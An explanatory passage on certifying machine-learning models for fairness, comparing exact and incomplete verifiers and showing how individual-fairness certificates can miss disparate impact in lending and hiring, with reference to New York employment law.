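A sound but incomplete verifier is better when an exact one would probably run out of time. It can report how much of the domain it has certified, which is more useful than a timeout, and it is fast enough for a company that retrains its model weekly to run every week. Incomplete methods are also better suited to certificates that must keep the model secret, because every step in the proof adds computation. FairProof's preparation work grows exponentially with the number of neurons, while PANDA's running time grows polynomially.

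With either kind of verifier, the auditor should first run a quick search for bias instances, since a single one shows that the model is not individually fair. If the auditor has only query access, or the question is about approval rates, sampling is a better choice than a verifier for individual fairness.

### Discrimination outside the stated property

A certificate covers only the property that the verifier checked. Suppose that 80 per cent of one racial group and 20 per cent of another live in the north of a city, and a lender approves everyone in the north and nobody else. If the property compares pairs of applicants who differ only in race, the lender always treats both the same, so an exact verifier will correctly certify it. Yet the lender approves one group at four times the rate of the other. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that removing a protected attribute from the training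 data does not remove bias, because other features correlated with it can carry the bias indirectly.

An employer whose hiring model has a flawless certificate of this kind could still face a discrimination claim in New York State. Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026) reports that the state now expressly prohibits neutral-looking employment practices that have a discriminatory impact, whatever the employer intended.

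Defenders of individual fairness can reply that its definition is adjustable. John and colleagues give every feature its own threshold, so an auditor can let the home address vary as well as race. The lender then fails, because two people who differ only in race and address get different decisions.

This works for an address, but it is too strict for income. If the tolerance on income is a dollar or more, every income cutoff produces bias instances, as with the two applicants whose incomes were a dollar apart. A model can then pass only by ignoring income completely, so raising the tolerance to a million dollars would not make the test any stricter.

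For yes-or-no decisions over the whole domain, widening a threshold therefore amounts to banning the model from using that feature. That is reasonable for an address that mainly stands in for race, but not for income, which a lender has good reason to use even if incomes differ between groups. The size of the threshold matters more in a local certificate, such as FairProof's radius around one customer, or when the model outputs a price or risk score and the definition allows small differences.

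An auditor also cannot measure disparate impact by widening thresholds. A lender that used a feature unrelated to any group would fail the wider test. A lender that relied only on income would pass a test with income held fixed, however unequal its approval rates were. The auditor has to measure those rates, and then someone has to judge whether the reason for a gap is acceptable. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for estimating such gaps with few queries, but warns that these measures too are only proxies for real harm.

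Local Law 144 also covers tools that substantially assist a recruiter without replacing them, so the recruiter may make the decision instead of the model. If two candidates get identical scores and the recruiter interviews only one, an auditor cannot tell from the model's certificate whether the recruiter discriminated.
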